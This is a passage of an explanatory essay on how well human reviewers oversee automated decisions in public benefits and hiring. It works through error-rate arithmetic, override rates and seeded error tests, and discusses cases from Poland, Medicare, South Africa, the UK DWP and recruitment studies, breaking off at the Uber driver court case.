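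A benefits system could give the caseworker a direct answer, such as "refuse", or prompt her to compare the March payslip with the claimant's declared earnings and draw her own conclusion. Spatola's results suggest that she would stay more alert with the prompt, though caseworkers may not behave like people using a chatbot in an experiment. The prompt would also take longer to use.

Reviewers are more likely to defer to AI when they are short of time or face no consequences for doing so. Spatola argues that it becomes rational for people to stop checking when they have productivity targets to meet and have repeatedly found the outputs helpful. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking*, ran six experiments on why employees deliberately skip checking AI output even when it contains systematic errors. They attribute this to employees not being held accountable for monitoring it. Zerilli and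 colleagues also report that people use algorithms more critically when they have to answer for their decisions.

Reviewers also rely less on a system after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, and they have little reason to check one that is nearly always right. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, keeping people vigilant costs more as errors become rarer, and oversight is cheaper when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. For example, a model that is unreliable only for self-employed claimants may be easier to oversee than one that makes the same number of errors at random.

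Explanations have a mixed record. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, and they didn't affect the Dutch officers' trust in the recommendations. In the 2026 analysis, people who received explanations gained more from AI, but the explanations may not have been the cause. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that could account for some of this. It suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a reason to scrutinise the output.

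### When review lowers the error rate

Three numbers determine what reviewers do to the error rate:

- e is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong
- s is the share of those errors that reviewers correct
- f is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override.

The error rate after review is then:

final error rate = e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they add. Review lowers the error rate only if the errors reviewers remove, es, are greater than the errors they add, (1 − e)f.

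A hypothetical agency reviews 10,000 proposed decisions. The software is wrong in 5 percent of them, and the reviewers correct 40 percent of its errors and wrongly override 2 percent of its correct outputs. They therefore correct 200 of the 500 wrong proposals, miss the other 300, and wrongly override 190 of the 9,500 correct ones. The agency ends up with 490 wrong decisions, so review lowers the error rate only from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. The reviewers override 390 proposals, or 3.9 percent of all cases, and are right in about half of them.

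Now suppose the reviewers correct 60 percent of the errors and wrongly override only 1 percent of the correct outputs. They correct 300 errors and add 95, which leaves 295 wrong decisions, or about 3 percent.

Even a small f, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override, can cancel the benefit of review when most outputs are correct. If the software's error rate, e, is 5 percent, there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so review reduces errors only if s, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, is more than 19 times f. The multiple is 4 when e is 20 percent and 99 when e is 1 percent. At a 1 percent error rate, reviewers who wrongly override 2 percent of correct outputs would roughly double the number of errors, even if they caught every error the software made.

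Reviewers who lower the error rate can therefore start to raise it when the system improves. If the developer of the first system cuts its error rate from 5 to 4 percent and the reviewers carry on as before, the final error rate is 4.3 percent, because the reviewers now add more errors than they remove. In practice s and f would probably change too, and s will fall if reviewers pay less attention to a more accurate system.

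The formula also helps interpret published experiments that report only accuracy. In the bird task, the AI alone was wrong 27 percent of the time, and people using the AI were wrong 10 percent of the time. People must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors, or 63 percent, and more if they also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. With the hotel reviews, the error rate rose from 27 to 31 percent, so people must have overridden at least 4 of every 73 correct answers, or about 5 percent.

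This arithmetic counts all errors equally, although a family that wrongly loses its rent money suffers more than an agency that wrongly pays one month's benefit. Suppose that the software's 500 errors are all wrongful refusals, the reviewers' 190 new errors are all wrongful payments, and a refusal does five times as much harm. The reviewers would then have prevented 1,000 units of harm and caused 190, even though they barely changed the error rate. Reviewers can also reduce the number of errors but increase the total harm. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, average gains can mask rare but severe failures of people and AI working together.

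### Override rates

An override rate is easy to collect because most case-management software can record when a person overrides a recommendation. The rate equals es + (1 − e)f in the notation above, so it mixes good and bad overrides. The table compares three invented teams that use software with a 5 percent error rate.

| Team | Errors corrected (s) | Correct outputs overridden (f) | Override rate | Final error rate |
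|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 1% | 3.95% | 2.95% |
| Middling | 40% | 2% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| Random | 4% | 4% | 4% | 8.6% |

The third team overrides one case in 25 without reading any of the cases. A manager who sees only the override rates can't distinguish this team from the careful one. A rate near zero doesn't prove rubber-stamping either. If the manager demands more overrides as proof of real oversight, reviewers can comply most easily by overriding more cases at random.

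The override rate becomes more useful if the agency also knows how often the software is wrong. It could estimate this by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output. If the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases and reviewers override 0.5 percent, they correct at most a tenth of its errors, even if every override is right.

An agency can also have a second person re-examine the overrides. When a decision has only two outcomes, each right override removes an error and each wrong one adds one, so review lowers the error rate exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. The share of right overrides is 76 percent for the careful team, 51 percent for the middling team, and 5 percent for the random team. If reviewers set an amount of money instead, they may replace one wrong figure with another, so the second person has to count those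 cases separately.

Re-examining overrides takes fairly little work because there are few of them, but it leaves out every error that the reviewers accepted. If 500 of 10,000 proposals were wrong and a team overrode only 10, correctly each time, it would score perfectly on this measure despite missing 490 errors.

### Seeded error tests

An agency can estimate s with a seeded error test, in which it mixes cases with known wrong outputs into reviewers' current work and counts how many they catch. To create these cases, it could attach wrong recommendations to old cases whose correct outcome it has established. Reviewers should not be able to recognise the test cases, and the agency has to stop decisions on them from taking effect.

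Deliberately putting wrong scores into live cases would raise ethical problems. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers could not ethically have run their study as a randomised trial, since it involved real allegations of child abuse. A fault in the county's system accidentally created something close to a seeded error test.

Suppose that reviewers catch 40 of 100 seeded errors. The best estimate of s is 40 percent, but another 100 cases would probably give a somewhat different result. The usual approximation for a 95 percent confidence interval is:

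p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share caught and n is the number of seeded cases. With p = 0.4 and n = 100, the margin is just under 10 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 30 to 50 percent. To halve the margin, the agency needs four times as many cases. With 20 seeded cases and 8 caught, the interval would run from about 20 to 60 percent.

For the invented agency with e = 5 percent and f = 2 percent, review lowers the error rate only if s is above 38 percent. The interval for s runs from 30 to 50 percent, so the final error rate could be anywhere from 5.4 percent, which is worse than no review, to 4.4 percent. A test with a hundred seeded errors is therefore too small to establish whether this agency's review reduces errors, although it does show that reviewers probably miss at least half of them.

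The test also needs cases with known correct outputs, so that the agency can estimate f, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override. Without them, a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score for catching the seeded errors. The test needs more correct outputs than seeded errors, because f is small and has a large effect on the result. If reviewers wrongly override 2 of 100 correct outputs, f could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 percent. At 7 percent, reviewers would add 665 errors in 10,000 cases, more than the software made.

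The interval accounts only for chance, and it assumes that the 100 results are independent. If five reviewers each handle 20 cases, one careless reviewer can lower the overall result, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The agency should at least look at each reviewer's results, although 20 cases are too few to judge anyone fairly.

The bigger problem is that seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Testers tend to invent mistakes they can recognise, such as a payslip with the wrong name on it. Using real errors from the past doesn't fully solve this, because the agency knows only about errors that somebody has already caught. Both methods leave out errors that nobody has thought of, so a seeded error test will often overestimate s.

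Reviewers who know that a test is under way may also read more carefully until it ends. If the agency adds many wrong outputs at once, errors become more common than usual and reviewers have more reason to look for them. Adding a few each week over several months would interfere less and would also show whether attention declines. Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, which a single test in the first week can't show.

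A single value of s can conceal large differences between groups of claimants. If reviewers accept the software's output more readily when it fits a stereotype, they will correct fewer of the errors that fit that stereotype. Suppose the invented software is wrong equally often for two groups of equal size, but reviewers correct 60 percent of its errors in one group and 20 percent in the other, so that s is still 40 percent overall. With f at 2 percent, the final error rate is 3.9 percent for the first group and 5.9 percent for the second, which means review lowers the error rate for the first group and raises it for the second. Fifty seeded errors per group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large in correction rates.

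## What does oversight look like in government benefits?

How much of a software error a caseworker can correct depends on where in the benefits process it occurs. Agencies use software at five main points.

| Step | What the software does | What the reviewer of one case can change | What the reviewer usually cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Checks whether a claimant meets the conditions, for example by looking for income in bank records | The refusal, if the reviewer may consider other evidence | The rule about what counts as income |
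| Amount | Calculates a payment or a number of hours of home care | The facts that go into the calculation, and sometimes the result | The formula |
| Selection for review | Picks existing claims for a check | The outcome of the check | Who gets checked |
| Fraud suspicion | Scores or flags a claim | Whether the agency pays, refuses or investigates | The delay that the flag has already caused |
| Debt recovery | Calculates an overpayment and starts to collect it | The size of the debt, and whether collection continues | Harm from money already collected, such as missed rent |

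Claimants quickly notice a wrong refusal because no money arrives. A wrong amount is harder to spot, especially when a formula turns dozens of questionnaire answers into hours of care, as one did in Arkansas. When an agency claims that someone owes a debt, that person has to disprove it, perhaps with payslips from years ago, as happened under Australia's Robodebt scheme.

One wrong fact can also cause errors at several points. If a claimant's file contains somebody else's wage record, software may cut her payment, flag her for fraud and calculate a debt for earlier months. A caseworker who cancels the debt but doesn't correct the record leaves the payment cut and the fraud flag in place.

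### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The program recommended a profile, and a counsellor made the final decision. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. Roughly a third were in profile III, for which most offices offered almost nothing. Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska, a Polish sociologist, has studied the program and the counsellors who reviewed its recommendations for about ten years.

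The program used simple fixed rules and no machine learning. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) reconstruct how it worked from ministry documents in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*. The program had 24 questions. The computer answered eight, including age and education, from existing records, and the counsellor answered the other 16 during an interview by choosing from preset options. Each answer or combination of answers earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people the ministry considered harder to employ. The program added up the points under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to work, multiplied the totals by fixed coefficients and compared the result with cut-offs.

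In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) examines what helps frontline staff supervise such a program and what prevents them from doing so. Earlier research had focused on the cognitive limitations that make people rely too much on software. She combined statistics with qualitative evidence and drew on research about how officials apply policy to individual cases. Her earlier project on the same program was to include a representative survey of job centres and 64 in-depth interviews in four localities, according to the plan published by its funder, Poland's National Science Centre (NCN).

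Counsellors rarely overrode the program. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites early ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, although 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed at least one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put corrections below 4 percent. Even if the program had put only 10 percent of people in the wrong profile, a change rate of 0.58 percent would mean that counsellors openly corrected at most 6 percent of its mistakes.

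The low rate doesn't mean that the program was accurate. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that it relied on unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and that its designers fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. By law, help should have matched each person's needs, but the ministry adjusted the formula to put about 60 percent of people in profile II and 20 percent in each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70 and 15 percent, and estimated that the later changes would affect the classification of more than a tenth of unemployed people. Counsellors could not have detected these problems by looking at one person's answers.

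Counsellors did not trust the program either. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why staff who were critical of the program were still reluctant to override it. In the 2025 study, Sztandar-Sztanderska identifies four types of factors that shaped oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The earlier papers help explain what these factors could mean in a job centre.

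Counsellors had very little time for each person. In 2014 each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. Interviews that December lasted an average of 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015 most took four minutes or less. One short-staffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day. Many interviews took place in shared offices, where people may not want to talk about an illness or a criminal record.

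Overriding the program took more work than agreeing with it. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification. If that took three minutes, a five-minute interview would last eight. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes, and the ministry could inspect them later. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned their decision.

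The ministry wanted counsellors to classify people uniformly, but it also gave them the final say. Its handbook said they could change a profile if a person's attitude seemed not to match their answers. That directs counsellors' attention to dishonest jobseekers and away from possible errors in the program. Practice also depended on local managers. In many offices the computer effectively decided, while in others its recommendation was one part of a broader assessment.

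This suggests that a training course on automation bias would have done little for Polish counsellors, who already doubted the program. But we don't know how much each condition mattered, because nobody gave some offices more time, or removed the justification box in others, to see whether counsellors then corrected more profiles.

Some counsellors influenced the results through the answers they entered. The list of 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work didn't include homelessness or a criminal record. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe counsellors who ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person, or looked for another problem on the list. Some made sure a homeless person ended up in profile III, whatever the program would have calculated.

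The official override rate therefore understates how much people shaped the decisions, but these workarounds were a poor substitute for open corrections. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the answer options from jobseekers, who couldn't see what the counsellor had ticked and couldn't appeal against their profile. A counsellor who put a homeless man in profile III may have described his situation realistically, but the man then lost access to nearly all help. Because the workarounds looked like ordinary answers, the ministry couldn't learn from them that its list was missing something.

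AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified the personal data in a statute, and the government withdrew the program in 2019.

### Medicare and private reviewers

A private firm may have a financial interest in what its reviewers decide. For example, many people in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. These insurers receive a fixed payment for each member, so they keep more money when they pay for less care.

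UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need rehabilitation in a nursing home after a hospital stay. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported, citing internal documents and former employees, that managers wanted to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If that is right, staff had even less freedom than the Polish counsellors. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions, saying that the prediction is a guide and that doctors decide under Medicare's rules.

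Families of patients who had died sued the company the same month. They allege that the tool has an error rate of 90 percent, because patients who appeal against a refusal win about that often. The appeal results are weak evidence of the tool's accuracy because very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest. In February 2025 a federal judge let the claims about breach of contract and good faith proceed and dismissed the others. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

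In January 2026, Medicare began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. Private technology companies use AI to help with prior authorisation, which means checking whether certain treatments, such as some nerve-stimulator implants, meet Medicare's conditions before it pays for them. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse.

Concentrating clinicians' time on refusals makes sense if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. But Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending their reviews prevent, so a clinician who overrules the software in a patient's favour can cost the employer money. Sterz and colleagues would ask whether such a reviewer has fitting intentions. The payment rule alone doesn't show that clinicians wrongly refuse treatment. Medicare could check by having independent clinicians decide a random sample of the same requests afresh.

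### South Africa's relief grant

In South Africa, claimants argued that the application process for a social grant left them with almost no way to correct the software. The government launched the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It pays R370 (about US$23) a month. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that, from April 2022, new regulations allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the result of an automated check as final. The check searched government databases and looked for income in applicants' bank accounts.

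The software could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money that the applicant was holding for someone else. It could read the bank record correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the record shows the amount of a payment but not the reason for it. The applicant knew the reason, but the appeal process was also online only. A reviewer who merely repeated the bank check would find the same deposit and refuse her again.

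The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated that the grant's target group was about 18.3 million people. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new application process. We can't tell from these figures how many refusals were wrong, because some of the earlier recipients may not have qualified.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in July 2023. They argued that the rules unfairly denied help to millions of people who were entitled to it. In January 2025 the High Court agreed and declared several regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It also found that online-only applications affected the rights to equality and social security.

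The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 25 August 2026, so the High Court's ruling may not be final. Gaffley interprets the case to mean that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful, but that the government has to monitor whether they respect constitutional rights.

### Choosing which Universal Credit claims to review

In 2026 the UK's DWP disclosed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help choose existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, its programme for checking whether payments are correct. This model is separate from the older one for benefit advances. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, Dame Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said that human judgement remains at the centre of the process. A spokesperson said that DWP staff will always make the decisions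 on selected cases.

Both statements can be true even if the model selects the wrong people, because the caseworker decides only whether the payment in one file is correct. She doesn't decide whether the department should have opened that file, and she never sees the files it didn't open.

The difference is clearer in an invented example where two groups have 50,000 claims each and 10 percent of each group's claims contain an error. The model selects 7,000 claims from one group and 3,000 from the other, and 21 percent of the selected claims in each group contain an error. In this example, caseworkers decide every selected claim correctly.

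| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Claims selected | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Errors found | 1,470 | 630 |
| Correct claims reviewed | 5,530 | 2,370 |
| Errors in claims nobody reviewed | 3,530 | 4,370 |

More than twice as many people in group A as in the other group go through a review that finds no error. The caseworkers can't see this disparity, because they find errors at the same rate in both groups. Although they decide every case correctly, their results could make the disparity worse. Group A accounts for 70 percent of the errors they find, so if the department retrains the model only on these results, without allowing for how it selected the claims, the model may overestimate group A's risk.

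Whoever oversees the selection has to compare the claims the model picks with claims picked at random, and needs the power to change or stop the selection. In the example, random selection would find errors in 10 percent of claims, so the model does about twice as well as chance, but it disadvantages group A. Healey's statement that DWP would consider alternatives if the model performs poorly is a commitment to this kind of oversight, although its value depends on what DWP measures.

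DWP's figures do not show what share of fraud its advances model prevents. In a letter to Parliament, the department said it has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. It infers the amount of fraud from wider statistics, and its estimate for 2024–25 ranges from £0 to £60 million. The model directly saved less than £5 million over three years. Those savings could be a large share of the fraud, or less than 3 percent a year if the true figure was near the top of the range.

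Critics also object to the burden that reviews place on honest claimants. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21 percent of reviews find payment errors. DWP said in an earlier announcement that it had looked at more than a million cases. At the Lab's rate, more than 790,000 of those reviews would have found no error. The 21 percent figure covers reviews in general, so it doesn't show how well the new model performs. Reviews can also help claimants, who may fall into debt when they have to repay money, and DWP says that reviews have prevented £1.7 billion in incorrect payments.

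The research group also says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. DWP says the trial will follow its existing safeguards and equality standards, but that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the system from abuse. That risk may justify not publishing the criteria, but it doesn't justify withholding them from an independent auditor. An independent audit matters because claimants who don't know why DWP selected them can hardly challenge the selection themselves.

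### Oversight beyond the caseworker

Selection rules are one reason to involve people long before a caseworker opens a file. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue for this early involvement in US public benefits. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, published the report with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports advocates who fight benefit cuts caused by technology. The report draws on existing research, experience of challenging benefits technology, and a workshop with officials, advocates, legal and technical experts, and people who receive benefits.

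They first recommend asking whether an algorithm suits the task, and not using one if it doesn't. Where an agency does use one, they want people involved in individual decisions and at every stage from early planning until the system is retired. Current recipients should have a say in whether the agency adopts a system and in how it designs and oversees that system.

This could have prevented some of the errors described above. Someone who has been homeless would probably have noticed that homelessness was missing from the Polish list of 22 reasons. A grant applicant could have told the South African government that people often receive deposits that aren't income. Both problems would have been much easier to fix before launch than after thousands of wrong decisions. But an agency still has to act on what recipients tell it, and a workshop can't replace tests on real cases.

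Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want agencies to give reviewers understandable information when they need it, enough time to analyse AI decisions, and support when they overturn them. They recommend dedicated jobs for this work. These jobs add to the cost of using the software and conflict with the reason many agencies buy it, which is to process more claims with less work.

According to the report, reviewers need training, but "it is not currently clear what that training should look like", or which competencies they require. Agencies are therefore supposed to choose an approach, monitor whether it works and keep supporting reviewers so that they continue to resist automation bias. The report also says that existing research doesn't establish which forms of oversight work best in benefits. For example, an agency might ask a reviewer to approve or reject a recommendation, or let her use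 the software more interactively, and nobody knows which would prevent more wrongful refusals.

Given these gaps, the report is best read as informed advice. It states more firmly that human oversight improves the outcomes of AI systems, but experiments on people and AI working together support this only under some conditions. This makes its recommendation to monitor the results more important.

### Reviewing one refusal

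Even without a proven training course, the cases above suggest what a caseworker should do with a single refusal. Imagine a claimant whose application for an income-tested grant failed because software found a deposit in her bank account. Her sister had sent her the money to pay for their mother's funeral. A sound review would go roughly like this:

1. The reviewer identifies the legal condition that the claimant supposedly failed. "The system found income" is not enough, because the law may define income more narrowly than the software does.
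2. She traces the deposit to the bank record and checks that the account, amount and dates are right.
3. She tells the claimant in plain language what counted against her, asks for an explanation and gives her time to reply. The claimant can answer by phone or in person if she has no internet access.
4. She decides the claim on all the evidence, ideally before she looks at the software's recommendation.
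5. If the refusal was wrong, she reverses it, arranges any back payment and cancels any fraud flag or debt that came from the same mistake.
6. She corrects the record, or marks the deposit as explained, so that next month's check doesn't cause another refusal.
7. She writes down her reasons whether she upholds the refusal or reverses it, and tells the claimant how to appeal.
8. She reports the cause to whoever runs the system if it could affect other people.

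The seventh step removes the imbalance in the Polish software, where only disagreement required an explanation. A short note such as "funeral costs, confirmed by sister's message and undertaker's invoice" is enough. If she upholds a refusal, the note should say which evidence persuaded her.

Review time can vary by case. If the bank record belongs to another person, the reviewer can reverse the refusal in minutes. Checking the funeral money takes longer because she has to wait for an answer, so an agency that counts only completed files per day would give her a reason to skip the third step. The agency could instead exclude the waiting time when it measures her pace.

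Sometimes the reviewer does everything right and still has to refuse the claim. If the regulations themselves count every deposit as income, neither the explanation nor the invoice will help the claimant. The reviewer can tell her that the rule caused the refusal and where to challenge it, and can report the case to the people responsible for the rule. But only the government, the legislature or a court can change the rule.

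## What does oversight look like in hiring, management and dismissal?

A person who meets the conditions for a benefit is entitled to it, so a caseworker can check a refusal against the rules. A hiring manager has no comparable rule for checking a rejection. Several applicants may be good enough for the job, and the employer almost never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done. Dismissal is often more like a benefits decision, because the employer accuses the worker of something specific and can check whether it happened.

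### Red, amber and green candidates

In March 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reported on its talks with about 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools. The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes how these tools commonly work. The software analyses a written application or a skills test, applies the recruiter's chosen weights for traits such as adaptability, and gives each candidate a "fit" score. Hiring managers look at the scores on a dashboard and select people for the next stage by hand.

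Most of the employers believed they were using decision support, because a manager selected the candidates. The ICO concluded that in practice they were making solely automated decisions. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but starts with the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO says the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which are therefore solely automated decisions.

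The case study doesn't settle whether decisions about the amber candidates are automated. By the same reasoning, a decision about one of them counts as human if the manager opened and considered that candidate's file, and as automated if not. Two candidates whom the same manager rejects for the same job can therefore have different rights.

In the contrasting example, similar software analyses interview answers and ranks the candidates. A recruiter reviews every candidate's scores, profile and answers, considers the tool's recommendation alongside other material such as CVs, and decides whether each candidate goes forward. The ICO considers this review meaningful. The recruiter checks every file, and the CVs may contain something that contradicts the ranking.

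Every candidate needs this, even though most of the low scorers really are unsuitable, because a manager who reads only the top of the list corrects only one kind of error. Suppose 300 people apply, and the software marks 60 green, 90 amber and 150 red. It has wrongly given green to 15 unsuitable people and red to 15 suitable ones. A careful manager who reads only the green files will catch most of the unsuitable people, which gives the employer a better shortlist, but she won't find the 15 suitable people marked red.

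The employer is also unlikely to learn of the mistake, because a suitable person whom the software marked red goes to work somewhere else. If an unsuitable person is let through, they may perform badly at the interview or in the job, and somebody will notice. If most of the 15 have something in common, such as an accent that the software transcribes badly, the employer won't discover it by checking the green files, however carefully.

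Reading 150 red files at four minutes each takes ten hours. The ICO accepts that companies design these tools to reduce human work, but it says human involvement must cover every candidate, not just the high scorers.

Employers can also lawfully treat the red rejections as automated and provide the Article 22C safeguards. A rejected candidate may well be better off this way than if a manager clicks to confirm the rejection without reading her file, since she at least learns that software rejected her. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 percent of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals said they already automated rejections entirely.

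### Screening with a biased recommendation

Reading every file helps only if the reader can reject a bad recommendation. In a University of Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people in the US, who screened applicants for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper.

In each round a participant saw a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) with equally good CVs, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The CVs signalled race through names and affiliations, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union. A participant who left out the unqualified candidate had to pick two men from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often each group got two of the three interviews.

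Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other three rounds, which came in random order, they saw recommendations that appeared to come from an AI system but were set by the researchers. One set was neutral. A moderately biased set either copied or reversed the preferences that three real language models had shown when ranking CVs. The severely biased set recommended both men from one group and nobody from the other.

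The table gives the results for the eight well-paid jobs, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants favoured them |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
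| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the two groups alike when they had no biased AI, but they reproduced an AI's moderate bias almost exactly and reduced severe bias only slightly. The pattern was similar for the eight low-paid jobs. Participants favoured white candidates 85 percent of the time when the AI recommended only white men, and 14 percent of the time when it recommended only the other candidates.

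However, these people weren't necessarily careless. All four serious candidates were equally good, so following the AI didn't lower the quality of the shortlist. Each participant also saw only one moderately biased set of recommendations, which wasn't enough for anyone to detect a preference for white men. Even the severe bias was hard to prove from a single shortlist, because two names drawn at random from the four would belong to the same group one time in three.

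The AI's recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor. Among these participants, the probability of favouring white candidates for the well-paid jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only the other group. Participants' hiring experience, familiarity with AI and stated beliefs about race made no clear difference. These comparisons were exploratory, so the findings are tentative and need testing in further research.

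The researchers also tested a possible remedy, an implicit association test, which some employers use in training on unconscious bias. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words or pictures into paired categories, here racial groups and high or low social status. People who are faster when "white" is paired with "high status" presumably associate the two. Some participants took the test before the screening task, and the rest took it afterwards.

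The University of Washington (2025) announced that bias dropped 13 percent among people who took the test first, but the paper supports a weaker claim. Taking the test first had a statistically significant overall effect on how participants' preferences varied between high-status and low-status jobs. The estimated preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs rose by about 13 percent, but when Wilson and colleagues compared individual conditions, none of the differences was significant. The effect also concerns stereotypes about race and jobs, so it doesn't establish that the test made anyone more resistant to the AI. This evidence is too weak for an employer to rely on a five-minute sorting exercise to protect applicants from a biased tool.

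The participants were online workers who earned a fixed fee, and most had little or no hiring experience. The researchers discarded 15 percent of the rounds because somebody had chosen the unqualified candidate, which suggests that many people read quickly. That may be realistic, since they chose the four-minute limit to match the pace of real screening.

### Professionals with money at stake

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran a larger experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that human oversight may not fully correct a biased AI and may add biases of its own.

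In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 528 members of the public play the applicants. The participants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and the researchers recorded their age, education, income and other details. The researchers then trained two models to predict who would do well. The "fair" model used age, education, income and a score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

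Each HR professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, with help from the fair model, the generic model or neither. They earned money for every sum that one of their chosen applicants had got right. The bankers made similar choices between borrowers and earned what one of their borrowers paid back.

These reviewers had information that real reviewers often lack. The screen showed how the model graded each characteristic of each applicant. The researchers told reviewers using the generic model that it considered gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told reviewers using the fair model that it considered neither.

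The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. On their own, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic model, they discriminated against both women and Italians.

This happened even though the professionals paid the models little attention. When a model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their result as algorithm aversion, whereas the Washington participants closely copied the AI's choices.

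Several differences could explain this. The professionals compared applicants who differed, had views about what mattered, and made 12 choices in a row. The Washington participants had to choose between equals in four minutes, and a recommendation is an easy way to break a tie. Neither experiment can show which difference mattered most. But a tool changed the balance between groups in both, so an employer can't assume that managers who often disagree with a tool are safe from its bias.

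A better check is to compare the people selected. The employer could have some managers shortlist without the recommendations, then see whether women, older applicants or ethnic minorities do worse when managers use the tool. Detecting a moderate bias this way takes many shortlists, and only large employers have enough.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of what was fair, they put the company first. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and said they couldn't judge its performance or their own without learning how decisions turned out. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent the profession, but their answers suggest that a manager who suspects that a tool discriminates may still follow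 it if she thinks the company wants her to.

### Uber drivers in the Amsterdam court

Employers also use software to manage people who already work for them. Uber manages its drivers through an app. If Uber blocks a driver's account, the driver can't take rides, so the block works much like a suspension or dismissal.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers from the UK and Portugal whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that specialist staff had investigated before anyone lost an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

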